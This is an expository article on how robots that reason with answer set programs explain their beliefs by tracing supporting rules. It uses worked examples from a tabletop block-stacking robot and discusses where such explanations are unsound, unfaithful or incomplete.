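# Explaining a robot's beliefs by tracing the rules that support them: how it works and where it fails

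## Robot beliefs, rules and the question "why do you believe that?"

Belief tracing is a way for a robot to explain why it believes something. It applies to robots that reason with a knowledge base, a store of explicit rules and facts that includes a record of what the robot has observed and done. A program looks for rules that yield the belief, then for whatever those rules depend on, and composes an answer from what it finds.

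In the main example in this literature, a robot arranges cubes, balls and toy animals on a table. A person asks why it believes that an object, labelled ob1, is unstable. The robot answers, "Because object ob2 is below object ob1, ob2 is small, and ob1 is big." The exchange comes from *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis, 2021). An earlier paper on the same robot, *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020), has the same question and answer.

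Two rules lie behind the answer. A rule has a head and a body, and the robot must believe the head when everything in the body holds. In slightly shortened notation, with the arrow for "if", commas for "and", ¬ for "it is false that" and $I$ for a moment in time, the rules are:

$$\neg stable(ob_1, I) \leftarrow small\_base(ob_1, I)$$

$$small\_base(ob_1, I) \leftarrow below(ob_2, ob_1, I),\ small(ob_2),\ big(ob_1)$$

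Under the robot's rules, an object with a small base is unstable, and a big object has a small base if a small object is below it. The robot's reply includes neither rule and doesn't mention the small base. The software composes replies by filling ready-made sentence templates with statements about objects, so a person who hears the reply learns which facts mattered but has to guess the general rule that connects them with instability. The guess is easy here but would be harder with an unfamiliar rule or a longer chain of rules.

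In this work, a robot believes a statement when the statement belongs to a set that its reasoning software computes from the knowledge base. This definition applies whether or not robots have minds.

### What the rules are about

The simplest unit in the knowledge base is the literal, a simple statement or its negation, such as "the purple cube is below the blue cube at step 3". The robot counts time in steps, and each action takes one step. Some literals concern properties that stay fixed, such as an object's size or whether its surface is flat or irregular. Others concern properties that change over time, called fluents, such as where an object is or whether the robot is holding it. Actions such as picking up and putting down change the fluents. A fact is a rule with an empty body, so the robot believes it unconditionally. The knowledge base also holds a history of which fluents the robot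 observed to be true or false at particular steps and which actions it carried out.

The robot needs rules of three kinds to reason about its table:

- A causal law states the effect of an action. If the robot puts a cube down on a block, the cube is on the block at the next step.
- A state constraint links things that hold at the same step. If the red cube is below the blue cube, the blue cube is above the red cube.
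- An executability condition forbids an action. The robot cannot pick up an object that is below another object.

Both rules in the instability example are state constraints. The program also has some general-purpose rules, including rules of inertia, under which things stay as they are unless something changes them. Without the inertia rules, a robot that put a cube on the table at step 1 would have no belief about where the cube was at step 3.

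### Answer sets and the two negations

Mota and colleagues write the knowledge base in a version of Answer Set Prolog, a language for stating rules, and a program called a solver computes its answer sets. An answer set is a consistent set of literals that the rules and facts justify without circular support. In *A primer on Answer Set Programming*, Provetti describes it as a possible view of the world that is compatible with the rules. Here it represents the robot's beliefs at every time step, so a single answer set includes what the robot believes about the table at step 0 and at step 5.

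If every condition in every rule is positive, the solver can find the answer set by starting with the facts, adding the head of each rule whose body already holds, and stopping when no rule adds anything new. The result is unique. *Counting Answer Sets of Disjunctive Answer Set Programs* (2025) restates the classical definition, under which each atom (a simple statement without a negation) that is true in the answer set must have a justification.

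A rule supports a belief when the belief is the rule's head and the rule's body holds in the answer set. Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026) use this definition in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, their survey of methods for explaining such programs ("XAI" is explainable AI, and "ASP" is answer set programming). Provetti instead says that a rule "supports" a literal if the literal is its head, and "justifies" the literal only if the rule's body holds too.

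Lifschitz, in *Two-Valued Logic Programs*, describes an answer set as consistent but possibly incomplete. So for any statement p there are three possibilities: the robot believes p, it believes p is false, or it has no belief either way. The language has two negations to express this. "¬p" means that the robot believes p is false. "not p", known as default negation, means only that the robot does not believe p, so it holds both when the robot believes p is false and when it has no belief either way.

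Mota and colleagues describe a robot that has picked up a book with an arm whose sensor is bad at detecting what the gripper holds. The book is in the hand, but the robot does not know it. One of its executability conditions forbids putting an object down if *not* in-hand, where *not* is default negation, so the robot cannot put the book down. If the designers had written the condition with ¬, it would block the action only when the robot was sure that the book was not in its hand. Default negation is more cautious here, and it makes the robot's behaviour depend on a belief it lacks.

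Default negation also complicates the search for answer sets, because the solver cannot determine in advance which statements will lack support. It has to assume that the robot does not believe certain statements, then check whether the rules leave exactly those statements unsupported. Sometimes more than one assumption passes this check. Provetti's smallest example has two rules, "happy if not sad" and "sad if not happy", and two answer sets, one in which the agent is happy and one in which it is sad.

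With rules of this kind, new information can remove an old conclusion, a property that logicians call nonmonotonicity. In ordinary deductive logic, a new premise can only add conclusions. The tabletop robot also has a softer version of its rule about top-heavy stacks, under which a large object above a small one is unstable unless the robot believes it is stable. Suppose the robot has used this rule to conclude that a ball on a small cube is unstable, and is then told that the ball is stable. The condition "not stable" no longer holds, so the rule no longer applies and the robot drops its belief that the ball is unstable, although nobody has deleted a rule or a fact.

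In a dialogue from the lecture slides *Cognition and Control in Integrated Robot Systems* (Sridharan, 2026), a person asks a book-carrying robot why it believes that the encyclopedia is in a room named office2. The robot replies that it assumed at time 0 that the encyclopedia was in the library, observed at time 4 that this was false, and then inferred office2. The assumption it withdrew was a default, a rule that holds unless there is evidence against it. A consistency-restoring rule lets the robot suppose that a default has an exception when its observations would otherwise contradict the knowledge base.

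### Where the beliefs come from

The tabletop robot is a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot with a camera on each gripper. Besides moving objects, it has to judge which objects hide others from view and which stacks are unstable. Its designers supply only some of its knowledge in advance, such as the rule that nothing can sit stably on an irregular surface, so it is harder to explain than a robot whose designers typed in every rule and fact.

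The robot observes through its cameras. A probabilistic algorithm identifies the objects in an image and estimates their attributes. To work out the spatial relations between objects, the software compares measurements from the image with models learned from labelled examples. There is one model for each of seven position words (such as "above", "behind" and "in") and three distance words ("touching", "not touching" and "far"). The result is a statement with a probability. If the probability is high, for instance 0.9 or more, the robot adds the statement to the knowledge base as a plain literal and treats it as certain from then on. The three literals in the reply about ob1 are of the kind that the cameras supply.

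The robot can also learn rules from experience. When its known rules fail on a labelled image, or when an action turns out differently from what they predict, it looks for regularities in its examples and turns the reliable ones into new rules. One learned executability condition in Sridharan's (2023) *Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics* is that the robot cannot pick up an object if it is already holding another. New rules join the old ones in the same knowledge base and take the same form, so a trace can use them, but the resulting explanation doesn't show whether a rule was learned or written by an engineer. In one dialogue, the robot explains that it did not put the orange cube on the blue cube "because the blue cube is small", and Mota and colleagues note that this answer rests on a learned default about large objects on small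 ones.

For each image, the robot first tries to use its rules to decide which objects are hidden and which stacks are unstable. If the rules give no answer, or give a wrong one during training, it passes the relevant parts of the image to a convolutional neural network, a classifier that maps pixels to labels using many numerical parameters tuned on examples. *Combining Commonsense Reasoning and Knowledge Acquisition to Guide Deep Learning in Robotics* (2022) describes the same order. The robot also uses the network's labelled training images to search for new rules. A judgement that a stack is unstable may therefore come from written rules, learned rules or a network that applies no rules.

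The more recent system in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) reasons with an ontology (a formal catalogue of concepts and the relations between them) and adds a language model to word its explanations.

### Three questions in one

With so many sources of belief, "why do you believe X?" is an ambiguous question. A person who puts it to the robot might want to know any of the following:

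- What in the knowledge base entails X? For the unstable object the answer consists of the two rules about bases and stability, together with the literals that ob2 is below ob1, that ob2 is small and that ob1 is big.
- What computation arrived at X? The answer is an account of what the software did: which assumptions the solver tried and dropped, in what order it drew its conclusions, or, if the rules were silent, what the neural network calculated from the image.
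- What in the world and the sensors caused X? Here the answer runs through the objects on the table, the light, the camera, the algorithm that estimated the sizes, and the threshold at which an estimate became a certainty.

A trace directly answers the question of entailment because it consists of rules and literals. But Provetti uses "entails" only for what holds in all of a program's answer sets, whereas a trace works within one of them. In his example with two answer sets, a trace could support "happy" by the rule "happy if not sad", although the rules do not entail "happy" in his stricter sense.

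The designers of a tracing method have to show whether its traces also reflect the computation. Eiter and colleagues point out that an answer set program has no explicit flow of control, and that most explanation methods start from a finished result and reconstruct reasoning that leads to it. Tracing on the tabletop robot also works this way, because the tracing program searches the rules and the answer set once both are in place.

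The tracing procedure keeps no log of the solver's computation, though the wording of the robot papers can suggest that it does. Mota and colleagues describe explaining how a belief evolved, and finding "the sequence of axioms that were activated" ("axiom" is their word for a rule). A trace does show evolution in one sense, because it can lead from a belief about step 5 back to an action at step 4, and so follow the history of the cubes on the table as the knowledge base represents it. But the solver need not have worked in that order. It may have settled step 5 before step 4, or gone through several failed assumptions about both, and the trace would look the same.

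When a person asks why the robot believed at the start that the red cube was below the blue cube, it answers that it observed this at step 0. That answer correctly reports what the knowledge base contains, but it does not explain how the cameras and image software produced the observation, or whether the observation was accurate. For some purposes, this missing information matters most. Mota and colleagues hope that explanations will help designers to improve the robot's algorithms and to establish accountability, and a designer whose robot has just toppled a stack will want to know which component caused the error.

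A trace is sound if every step validly applies a rule in the knowledge base, and faithful if it matches the process that actually produced the belief. Soundness can be checked using the trace, the rules and the answer set, but checking faithfulness requires independent information about what the software did. Neither property guarantees that the belief is true, because a sound or faithful trace can still start from a camera error.

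Because the tabletop robot combines rules with a neural network, a trace of its beliefs could be sound without being faithful. Suppose its rules don't settle whether a stack is stable, and the neural network labels it unstable. Later the robot learns a rule from other images that also covers this stack. If a person then asks why the robot originally judged the stack unstable, a trace can cite the new rule together with the recorded observations. The trace would be sound because each step is valid, but it would not be faithful, because the rule did not exist when the robot formed the belief.

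## How a robot traces a belief back through its rules

The tabletop robot starts with the belief a person asks about and works backwards through the rules. The answer set determines which rules apply. Mota and Sridharan published the procedure in 2020, and Mota and colleagues gave a fuller account in 2021. They adapted it from proof trees, which other researchers had built for ordinary deductive logic.

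### The four steps

The program builds a tree with the belief at its root:

1. Select the rules whose head matches the belief.
2. Instantiate the body of each selected rule (replace its variables with particular objects and times) and check whether the answer set supports the resulting literals.
3. Add a branch for each rule that passes, and store the rule and its body literals there.
4. Treat those literals as new beliefs to explain, and repeat steps 1 to 3 until no further rule supports anything at the end of a branch.

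The same procedure in pseudocode:

```
TRACE(belief, rules, answer_set):
    node = new tree node for belief
    for each rule whose head matches belief:              # step 1
        for each way to instantiate the rule's body:      # step 2
            if the whole body holds in answer_set:
                add a branch to node with the rule
                    and its body literals                 # step 3
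                for each literal in the body:             # step 4
                    attach TRACE(literal, rules, answer_set)
    return node
```

Matching a belief to a rule's head fixes only the variables in the head. If the head is "the robot does not pick up object A" and the body is "A is below B", the belief determines A, but the program has to search the answer set for a B that makes the body true. There may be several, or there may be none, in which case the program stops considering the rule for this belief.

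A knowledge base usually has several rules with the same head, and at any moment only some of their bodies hold. The check in step 2 uses the answer set to find which of these rules apply. Without the answer set, the program could list every possible reason for a belief but couldn't identify which ones applied.

The published steps don't check whether a belief already appears higher up the tree, so some branches are circular. When several branches support a belief, the 2021 program picks one at random.

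### Why the robot did not pick up the purple cube

In the main worked example, the robot's goal is to put a yellow ball on an orange cube. A blue cube is in the way, so the robot moves it onto a purple cube and then puts the ball on the orange one. Afterwards, a person asks why the robot did not pick up the purple cube at step 3.

The root of the tree is the negative belief that the robot does not pick up the purple cube at step 3. The trace follows, with the notation slightly shortened.

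**Line 1.** The program finds an executability condition with a matching head:

$$\neg occurs(pickup(R, O_1), I) \leftarrow below(O_1, O_2, I)$$

Matching sets $R$ to the robot, $O_1$ to the purple cube and $I$ to 3. The program then looks for an object that the purple cube is below at step 3 and finds the blue cube. The new belief to explain is $below(purple, blue, 3)$.

**Line 2.** A state constraint links opposite position words. If one of them holds between two objects, the other holds with the objects in reverse order:

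$$relation(S_1, O_1, O_2, I) \leftarrow relation(S_2, O_2, O_1, I),\ complement(S_2, S_1)$$

Here $S_1$ is "below" and $S_2$ is "above". The knowledge base contains the fixed fact that the two are complements, which needs no further explanation. The only literal left to explain is $above(blue, purple, 3)$.

**Line 3.** Another state constraint makes anything that is on an object also above it:

$$above(O_1, O_2, I) \leftarrow on(O_1, O_2, I)$$

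The answer set contains $on(blue, purple, 3)$, so this becomes the next belief.

**Line 4.** A causal law gives the effect of putting something down:

$$on(O_1, O_2, I+1) \leftarrow occurs(putdown(R, O_1, O_2), I),\ O_1 \neq O_2$$

The time in the rule's head is $I+1$, so $I$ must be 2 to match a belief about step 3. The answer set contains the action of putting the blue cube on the purple cube at step 2, and the branch ends with that action. In Mota and colleagues' summary, the robot could not pick up the purple cube because it had just placed the blue cube on top of it.

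Lines 1 to 3 concern step 3, and only line 4 refers to an earlier step. Two of the first three lines mostly restate one spatial fact in different words. A person would probably skip from the forbidden pick-up straight to the action, but the program needs the intermediate lines because the executability condition uses "below" and the causal law uses "on".

The published tree also includes a second executability condition with a matching head, under which the robot cannot pick anything up while it is holding something. The tree has no beliefs under this rule because the robot had just put the blue cube down, so its hand was empty and the rule's body was not satisfied.

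The 2021 paper shows a second tree of the same shape, for the belief that the purple cube was below an orange cube at step 5. That branch ends with the robot putting the orange cube on the purple one at step 4. The branches in both trees are short because each question is about the step immediately after the action. If the person had asked about step 8, the causal law would not have matched, and the trace would have gone back one step at a time through the rules of inertia. An explanation that repeated each of these steps ("it was there at step 7, because it was there at step 6") would be sound but tedious.

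A trace can also stop early because the robot lacks a rule. In one simulated scene, the robot explains that it did not pick up a green cylinder at step 5 "because the white cube was on the green cylinder". When the person asks why it believed that, the robot can answer "Because I put the white cube on the green cylinder at time step 4" only after it has learned the causal law in line 4. Before that, the robot has a record of the action and believes the result, but no rule connects them, so the search from the result never reaches the action.

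### Why the robot believes that an object is unstable

The opening example of ob1 takes two rounds, starting from the root $\neg stable(ob_1, I)$. In the first round, the program finds the rule that links small bases to instability and checks that the answer set includes $small\_base(ob_1, I)$. In the second, it finds the rule for having a small base, whose three conditions concern the position of ob2 and the sizes of both objects. All three hold, so the program stores them together on one branch, and the robot gives these three literals as its answer.

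The answer has to include all three conditions, because the rule applies only if they all hold. A small object under another small object doesn't give the upper object a small base in this sense. The papers describe explanations as paths from the root to the leaves, which suits the purple cube, where each line leads to one substantial new literal. For ob1, a single path would end at only one of the three conditions.

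The two examples also stop at different depths. In the trace for the purple cube, the program reaches the belief that one object is below another and then explains it by an earlier action. In the answer about ob1, the program stops at the same kind of belief. Under step 4 it should continue if the knowledge base has a rule for that belief, and the rule relating "below" to "above" is such a rule. So the robot's reply need not reach the bottom of the tree.

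The sample dialogues vary in the same way. When asked about the green cylinder, the robot first names a spatial relation and mentions the action only when the person asks again. When asked why it did not pick up the white cube at step 0, it immediately gives the observation at the end of the branch: "Because I observed the green cylinder on the white cube at step 0." Both are "why not" questions about a blocked pick-up. Mota and colleagues state no general rule for where a reply should stop.

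### Questions about plans and actions

People also ask what the robot did and why. Fox, Long and Magazzeni proposed in 2017 that any explainable planning system should be able to describe its plan, justify an action in it, and justify not taking another. Mota and colleagues cover these three requests as well as questions about beliefs. The robot answers all four from the same knowledge base and answer set, but uses the rules differently for each.

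Describing a plan requires no rules. The program reads the actions from the answer set in order and turns each into a sentence, such as "I picked up the blue cube" or "I put the blue cube on the table." The description doesn't include the goal or any reason for the order of the actions.

**Justifying an action** requires the program to look forward. A trace from "the robot picked up the blue block at step 0" back to earlier facts would at best show that the action was possible. The person wants to know what it was for. So the program takes each later action in the plan, finds the rules that could have forbidden it, and looks through their bodies for a literal that the action in question removed. A literal counts as a reason for action X at step $I$ if:

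- it appears in the body of a rule that forbids some later action Y;
- it holds in the answer set at step $I$;
- it no longer holds at step $I+1$.

Suppose the robot picked up the blue block at step 0, put it on the table at step 1 and picked up the orange block at step 2. Under an executability condition, the robot cannot pick up an object that is below another. The orange block was below the blue block at step 0 but not at step 1. The program pairs the literal that places the orange block below the blue one with the pickup at step 2, and the robot answers that it had to pick up the orange block, which was under the blue one.

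This method finds only the obstacles that an action removed, not the action's full purpose. If the person asks about step 1 instead, the obstacle is that the robot was holding the blue block and can't pick up one object while holding another. That explains why the robot put the block down, but not why it chose the table. The last action of a plan doesn't make any later action possible, so its justification would have to come from the goal, which the published steps for this question don't use.

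The answer can also leave out reasons. In a dialogue about another plan, the robot moves a blue cube, then an orange cube, then a red cube. A person asks why it picked up the blue cube, and it replies that it had to pick up the red cube, which was below the blue one. The orange cube was also below the blue one, and the robot had to pick it up before the red one.

**Justifying an action not taken** is closest to an ordinary trace. The program puts the negated action at the root, as with the purple cube, and looks for executability conditions that prevented the action. When a person asks why the robot did not put the blue cube on a tennis ball at step 1, it replies, "Because the tennis ball has an irregular surface."

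The algorithm printed in the 2021 paper doesn't quite match this description. It keeps only literals that hold at the step in question and stop holding at the next, which is the test used to answer "why this action?" As written, it would exclude the tennis ball's surface, which never changes. The paper's text requires only that the literals hold at that step, and the sample answers match the text.

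A more serious limit is that the obstacle a trace identifies, though real, may have had no influence on the robot's plan. Robots leave most actions undone because they have no use for them. At step 3, the robot could not have picked up the purple cube, but its goal was to put a ball on the orange cube, and nothing suggests that it would have picked up the purple cube if it could have.

Both early papers include an answer that depends on the robot's goal. In one, a person asks the robot why it did not pick up a toy pig, and it says, "Because the pig is not related to the goal." No executability condition has that body, so the search that Mota and Sridharan describe for "why not" questions couldn't have found this answer. In the other, the first conference version of the work by Mota and colleagues, the robot has to put the pig on the orange block. A person asks why it didn't pick up the pig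 first, and the robot answers, "Because the blue block is on the orange block." The blue block prevented the robot from putting the pig on the orange block but not from picking it up, so this answer depends on the goal and on the step that would have come next. A general method for "why not" questions would have to compare the actual plan with one that includes the proposed action.

### From a spoken question to a literal

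The program can start a trace only from a literal, so a person's English question must first be converted into one. Speech recognition software transcribes the question if it is spoken. A part-of-speech tagger then labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and the software uses a word list to reduce inflected forms to a base form, so "picked" and "picking" both become "pick". WordNet, a database of word meanings, supplies synonyms and antonyms that the software can use to map the person's wording onto the robot's controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of words for the objects, relations and actions that the knowledge base covers.

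The software uses the processed text to tell whether the person has set a goal or asked a question. It sends a goal to the planner, but turns a question into literals and passes them to the program analyser, which does the tracing. For example, if the person asks why the robot believed at the start that the red cube was below the blue one, the program analyser is asked to explain $below(red, blue, 0)$.

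A controlled vocabulary makes this translation dependable but restricts what people can ask. They can ask about an object's position or size, but if they ask whether a stack looks "dodgy", the system can help only if it can map that word to something like "unstable". The tracing program never receives the parts of a question that have no counterpart in the knowledge base, such as surprise or suspicion.

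Sometimes the question omits a detail that the literal needs. When a person asks "Why did you not put down the orange cube on the blue cube?" without giving a time, the robot looks for the step at which it put the orange cube somewhere else. The plan contains only one such step, so the robot answers about that step.

### Ambiguous questions

If there are several candidates, the robot has to find out which one the person means. Mota and Sridharan (2021), in *Answer me this*, gave a simulated version of the robot a way to ask. A person says "Please pick up the yellow object" in a scene with a yellow duck, a yellow cylinder and a yellow block. The robot can ask about size, about shape, or about both, and it chooses by three measures in a fixed order:

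- *Unambiguity* favours attributes that match the fewest candidates. All three yellow objects are of medium size, so a question about size alone would be useless.
- *Human confusion* favours questions with few attributes. Shape alone separates the objects, so the robot doesn't ask about size and shape together.
- *Attribute rank* breaks any remaining tie, by how readily people use an attribute and how the robot's detection of it scores.

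The robot therefore asks, "What is the shape of the yellow object?" The rank, which it did not need here, is a weighted sum:

$$rank = \alpha \times human\ preference + \beta \times detection\ complexity$$

In the paper's example, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4. Colour scores 0.5 for preference and 0.9 for detection, which gives $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.66$. Size comes to 0.5 and shape to 0.36, so the robot would prefer to ask about colour. The paper describes detection complexity as the difficulty of detecting an attribute, but a higher value raises the attribute's rank. The formula makes sense only if the number measures ease of detection.

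The robot can also use traces to guess what a person means. Suppose the person says, "Put the green mug on the yellow object." For each yellow object, the program tries to trace a negated action, such as "the robot does not put the mug on the duck". It finds support for ruling out the duck, which has an irregular surface, and the cylinder, which has a red block on top. It finds none for ruling out the yellow block, so the robot asks, "Do you want the mug on top of the yellow block?"

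To make this guess, the robot assumes that people ask for what is already possible, or at least easy. But the robot could have cleared the red block off the cylinder first, and a person might want that. The assumption fails in the next dialogue. The person asks for the yellow object on the green cube, and the robot proposes the duck because nothing is on top of it. The person answers, "No. Please move the yellow cylinder on top of the green cube." The robot first moves a mug, a red cube and a yellow cube out of the way, then moves the cylinder. Because the robot asked before it acted, the person could correct its mistake in one reply.

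Later in that dialogue, the person asks why the robot put "the cube" on the table. The robot had put two cubes there, so it asks which colour, and the person says "yellow". It then explains that it had to put the cylinder on the green cube and that the green cube was below the yellow one. This answer doesn't follow from the published test for "why this action?" The green cube stopped being below the yellow cube when the robot picked the yellow cube up, one step before putting it on the table. By that test, the green cube's being below the yellow one justifies the pick-up. The answer is still sensible if we treat picking up and putting down as one move, as people tend to do.

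### How much of the path to say

Once the program has a tree, it has to decide how much of it to tell the person. In *Answer me this* by Mota and Sridharan, a second version of the disambiguation paper, the program chooses the shortest of the competing explanations and breaks ties at random. Length is easy to measure, but the shortest explanation may be one the listener already knows.

Sridharan and Meadows, in *Towards a Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had proposed a more general scheme in 2019. They describe every explanation by its position on three axes:

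- *Abstraction* is the level of detail in the robot's description of the world. It can speak of cups in rooms, or of cup handles in the grid cells that make up a room.
- *Specificity* is what the explanation concentrates on. Asked why it took the longer of two corridors, the robot can mention only how crowded they were, or it can add its energy level, its ability to move safely and its aim of balancing safety against finishing the task.
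- *Verbosity* is how comprehensive the answer is. Asked about a plan, the robot can give just the last action and how it achieves the goal, or all the actions, or all the actions with the preconditions and effects of each.

Sridharan and Meadows contrast their approach with earlier work by Rosenthal and colleagues, whose robot described its routes through a building by abstraction, specificity and locality (the part of the route to report). They object that those methods were hard-coded for that kind of travel and would not carry over to other tasks. Their own examples include a simulated robot that delivers objects in an office and another that bakes biscuits.

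The method has six steps. The robot parses the question, chooses a position on each axis, determines what it has to describe, reasons with its knowledge to find the relevant elements, constructs and words the explanation, and uses the person's feedback to revise the position. It therefore decides how much to say before it has found the relevant elements. If the relevant fact is unusual and deserves more detail, the person has to ask for it.

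An explanation can leave out different information along each axis. A coarse description of a failed delivery might mention the cup and the room but not the handle that the gripper missed. A brief account of a plan leaves out the earlier actions and the conditions that made them necessary. Low specificity is the most likely to mislead, because a listener who hears only that the shorter corridor was crowded may conclude that the robot would have taken it if it had been empty. That conclusion could be wrong if the robot's energy level also affected its choice, even though the robot said nothing false.

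Mota and colleagues list varying the abstraction, specificity and verbosity of the tabletop robot's explanations as future work, and say they plan to build on the earlier theory. The content of these explanations would come from the tree. For the purple cube, a terse answer could be "the blue cube was on it", and a fuller one could add the action at step 2 and the rule against picking up covered objects.

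### What the listener already believes

A good answer also depends on the listener. In *Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning and Theory of Mind for Transparency in HRI*, Jakubczak, Sridharan and Mansouri give a simulated household robot a model of each user's beliefs. The model has the same format as the robot's own knowledge base, with rules for how the user's beliefs change and a history of events. The robot computes an answer set from this model and treats it as what the user believes.

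In one example, a retired woman called Mary asks the robot to fetch her cookbook, which she usually keeps in a box in the kitchen. The robot finds a crossword puzzle in the box instead, and eventually finds the cookbook in the living room. Mary asks why it went to the living room.

The robot first lists the relevant objects. It includes the cookbook and itself because they are part of the goal, and every room in the house because the question is about a room. It then compares Mary's beliefs about these objects with its own and finds a conflict. Mary believes the cookbook is in the kitchen, but the robot believes it is in the living room. The robot keeps only the cookbook, the kitchen and the living room on its list, because these are the objects involved in the conflict. Finally, it selects the entries in its history that mention only these objects, and explains that it found the cookbook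 in the living room, possibly because someone had moved it there from the kitchen.

This answer addresses Mary's mistake, which a random branch of a trace would do only by luck. But Mary also wrongly believes that the cookbook is inside the box. Although the robot's model of her includes this false belief, the robot leaves out the box because it appears in neither the question nor the goal. The robot mentions the crossword puzzle only after Mary asks a second question, "What was in the box instead of the cookbook?"

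The method selects literals by the objects they mention, while a trace selects them by the rules that connect them to the belief, so the two can select different literals. For example, a locked bedroom door might be the reason the robot went to the living room, but the narrowing step would remove it because Mary and the robot agree about the bedroom. The robot may also leave out a fact Mary needs if it wrongly assumes she already knows it. Jakubczak and colleagues take the model of the user as given, and they demonstrate the method on worked examples without testing it on people.

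### Filling the template

In the last stage, the tabletop robot's program puts the selected literals into sentence templates, and speech software can read the result aloud. For some answers, the robot also highlights the regions of the image that show the objects involved, so that a person can see which cube the answer refers to. Some newer systems use a language model to word the explanation instead of templates.

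Templates copy whatever the literals contain, including the order of the objects. In the example of the white cube at step 0, the last literal of the branch appears in the papers as "the white cube is on the green cylinder", but the robot correctly says that the green cylinder was on the white cube. The printed literal is presumably a mistake. If the knowledge base contained such a mistake, the template would turn it into a fluent but false sentence.

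The robot's answer can also miss the point of a question that the software has parsed correctly. In one dialogue, a person tells the robot to put a tennis ball on a small blue cube. A default in the knowledge base treats such stacks as unstable, so the robot has to assume an exception before it can plan the move. Afterwards the person asks, "Why do you believe that the ball is on the blue cube?" Mota and colleagues present this question as a way to explore the exception. The robot replies, "Because I observed the ball on the blue cube in step 2." This answer gives evidence for that belief but leaves out the default and the exception the robot had to assume.

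## Beliefs with several supports, circular supports or no positive support

The tabletop robot often has more than one reason for a belief. For example, two rules support its belief that a large ball on top of a small rubber duck is unstable. Under one rule, anything above an object with an irregular surface is unstable, and the duck has an irregular surface. The default about top-heavy stacks also applies, because the ball is large and the duck is small. When a person asks why the robot holds this belief, the tracing program builds a branch for each rule.

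The 2021 program picks one of the branches at random, and Mota and colleagues leave comparing them to future work. Either answer would be sound but could mislead. A person who hears only about the irregular surface might replace the duck with a small flat cube, but the ball would still be unstable under the robot's rules. A person who asks the same question twice might get two different answers and conclude that the robot's beliefs had changed.

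Mota and Sridharan's disambiguation program picks the shortest explanation, which makes the answer more repeatable but always leaves out the longer reason. Eiter and colleagues mention a method by Erdem and Oztok that can instead return several different explanations of the same belief.

### How traces multiply

Even with only two rules per belief, the number of traces grows quickly along a chain. Take a fact $b_0$ and a chain of beliefs $b_1, \dots, b_k$, where each belief has two rules that use the one before:

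$$b_i \leftarrow b_{i-1},\ c_i \qquad\qquad b_i \leftarrow b_{i-1},\ d_i$$

Suppose every $c_i$ and $d_i$ is a fact, so that all the rules apply. A trace of $b_i$ begins with one of its two rules and continues with any trace of $b_{i-1}$. If $N_i$ is the number of traces of $b_i$, then $N_0 = 1$ and $N_i = 2N_{i-1}$, so

$$N_k = 2^k$$

A chain of 20 beliefs needs only 40 rules and 41 facts, but its last belief has 1,048,576 traces. In general, as long as no support is circular, the count for a belief $b$ is a sum over the rules that support it, and each rule contributes the product of the counts for its conditions:

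$$N(b) = \sum_{r \text{ supports } b}\ \prod_{q \in body(r)} N(q)$$

A program can avoid most of this growth by storing the traces as a graph in which each belief appears once. The graph for the chain of 20 then contains only 40 rules and 41 facts. The published procedure for the tabletop robot instead builds a tree, which repeats everything below $b_{i-1}$ under both rules for $b_i$.

Some methods keep all the alternatives in view. Fandinno and Schulz (2018), in *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming*, survey several, including one that attaches an algebraic expression to each belief. In these expressions, $*$ joins causes that act together, $+$ separates alternative causes, and a dot marks the application of a rule. Suppose $r$ and $s$ are facts, rule $r_2$ derives $q$ from $r$, rule $r_3$ derives $q$ from $s$, and rule $r_1$ derives $p$ from $q$. The expression for $p$ is

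$$r \cdot r_2 \cdot r_1 + s \cdot r_3 \cdot r_1$$

Each term of the sum is one trace. The algebra includes an absorption law, $t = t + u \cdot t \cdot w$, which removes any trace that only adds steps to another trace in the sum. It removes none of the traces for the chain of 20, because none of them contains another.

Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz (2020), in *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming*, present xclingo, a program that prints each alternative as a separate tree. Their example is a faulty circuit. An agent closes switch s1, which should activate a relay that closes switch s2 and lights a bulb, but the bulb stays dark. The circuit's logic program has three answer sets, in which there was a power surge, something broke the bulb, or both happened. When both happened, xclingo prints two trees for the dark bulb, one leading to the broken bulb and the other to s2 being open at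 the start. The 2020 version guarantees that its trees are correct derivations but not that they are minimal.

### Circular support

A rule can pass the tracing program's test and still give no reason for a belief. The robot's knowledge of opposite position words yields these two rules about a pair of cubes (leaving out the time step):

$$above(blue, purple) \leftarrow below(purple, blue)$$

$$below(purple, blue) \leftarrow above(blue, purple)$$

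In the set that contains both literals, each is the head of a rule whose body holds, so each has a support. But if the robot has no other information about the cubes, each literal is the only reason to believe the other.

The definition of an answer set, which Gelfond and Lifschitz introduced in 1988, rules out this set. To test a candidate set $M$ against a program $P$ with instantiated rules, we build a simpler program called the reduct:

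1. Delete every rule whose body contains "not p" for some p in $M$.
2. Delete the remaining "not" conditions from the rules that are left.

If $pos(r)$ is the set of ordinary conditions in rule $r$, and $neg(r)$ is the set of literals that appear after "not", the reduct is

$$P^M = \{\, head(r) \leftarrow pos(r) \;\mid\; r \in P,\ neg(r) \cap M = \emptyset \,\}$$

The reduct contains no default negation. If each rule has a single literal as its head, the reduct has a unique minimal model, the smallest set that satisfies all its rules. We can build this model from the facts, rule by rule. The candidate $M$ is an answer set if it is consistent and equals this minimal model.

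The two rules about the cubes contain no "not", so taking the reduct leaves them unchanged. With no facts to start from, their minimal model is empty. The set containing "above" and "below" therefore fails the test, and the empty set passes.

Now suppose the robot observes that the blue cube is on the purple one. The literal $on(blue, purple)$ becomes a fact, and the robot also has the rule that anything on an object is above it. From this fact we derive "above" and then "below", so all three literals are in the answer set. Two rules now support "above". One depends on the observed fact, but the other depends on "below", which is supported only by "above". The tracing program's check accepts both rules because it tests only whether a rule's body holds in the answer set.

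A trace is well-founded if no belief in it appears beneath itself. Every belief in an answer set has at least one such trace. Each literal enters the minimal model at some stage, through a rule whose ordinary conditions were all added earlier. If the trace uses that rule for each literal, every step moves to an earlier stage, so the trace must end. Pontelli, Son and Elkhatib (2008) prove a similar result for their explanation graphs in *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics*.

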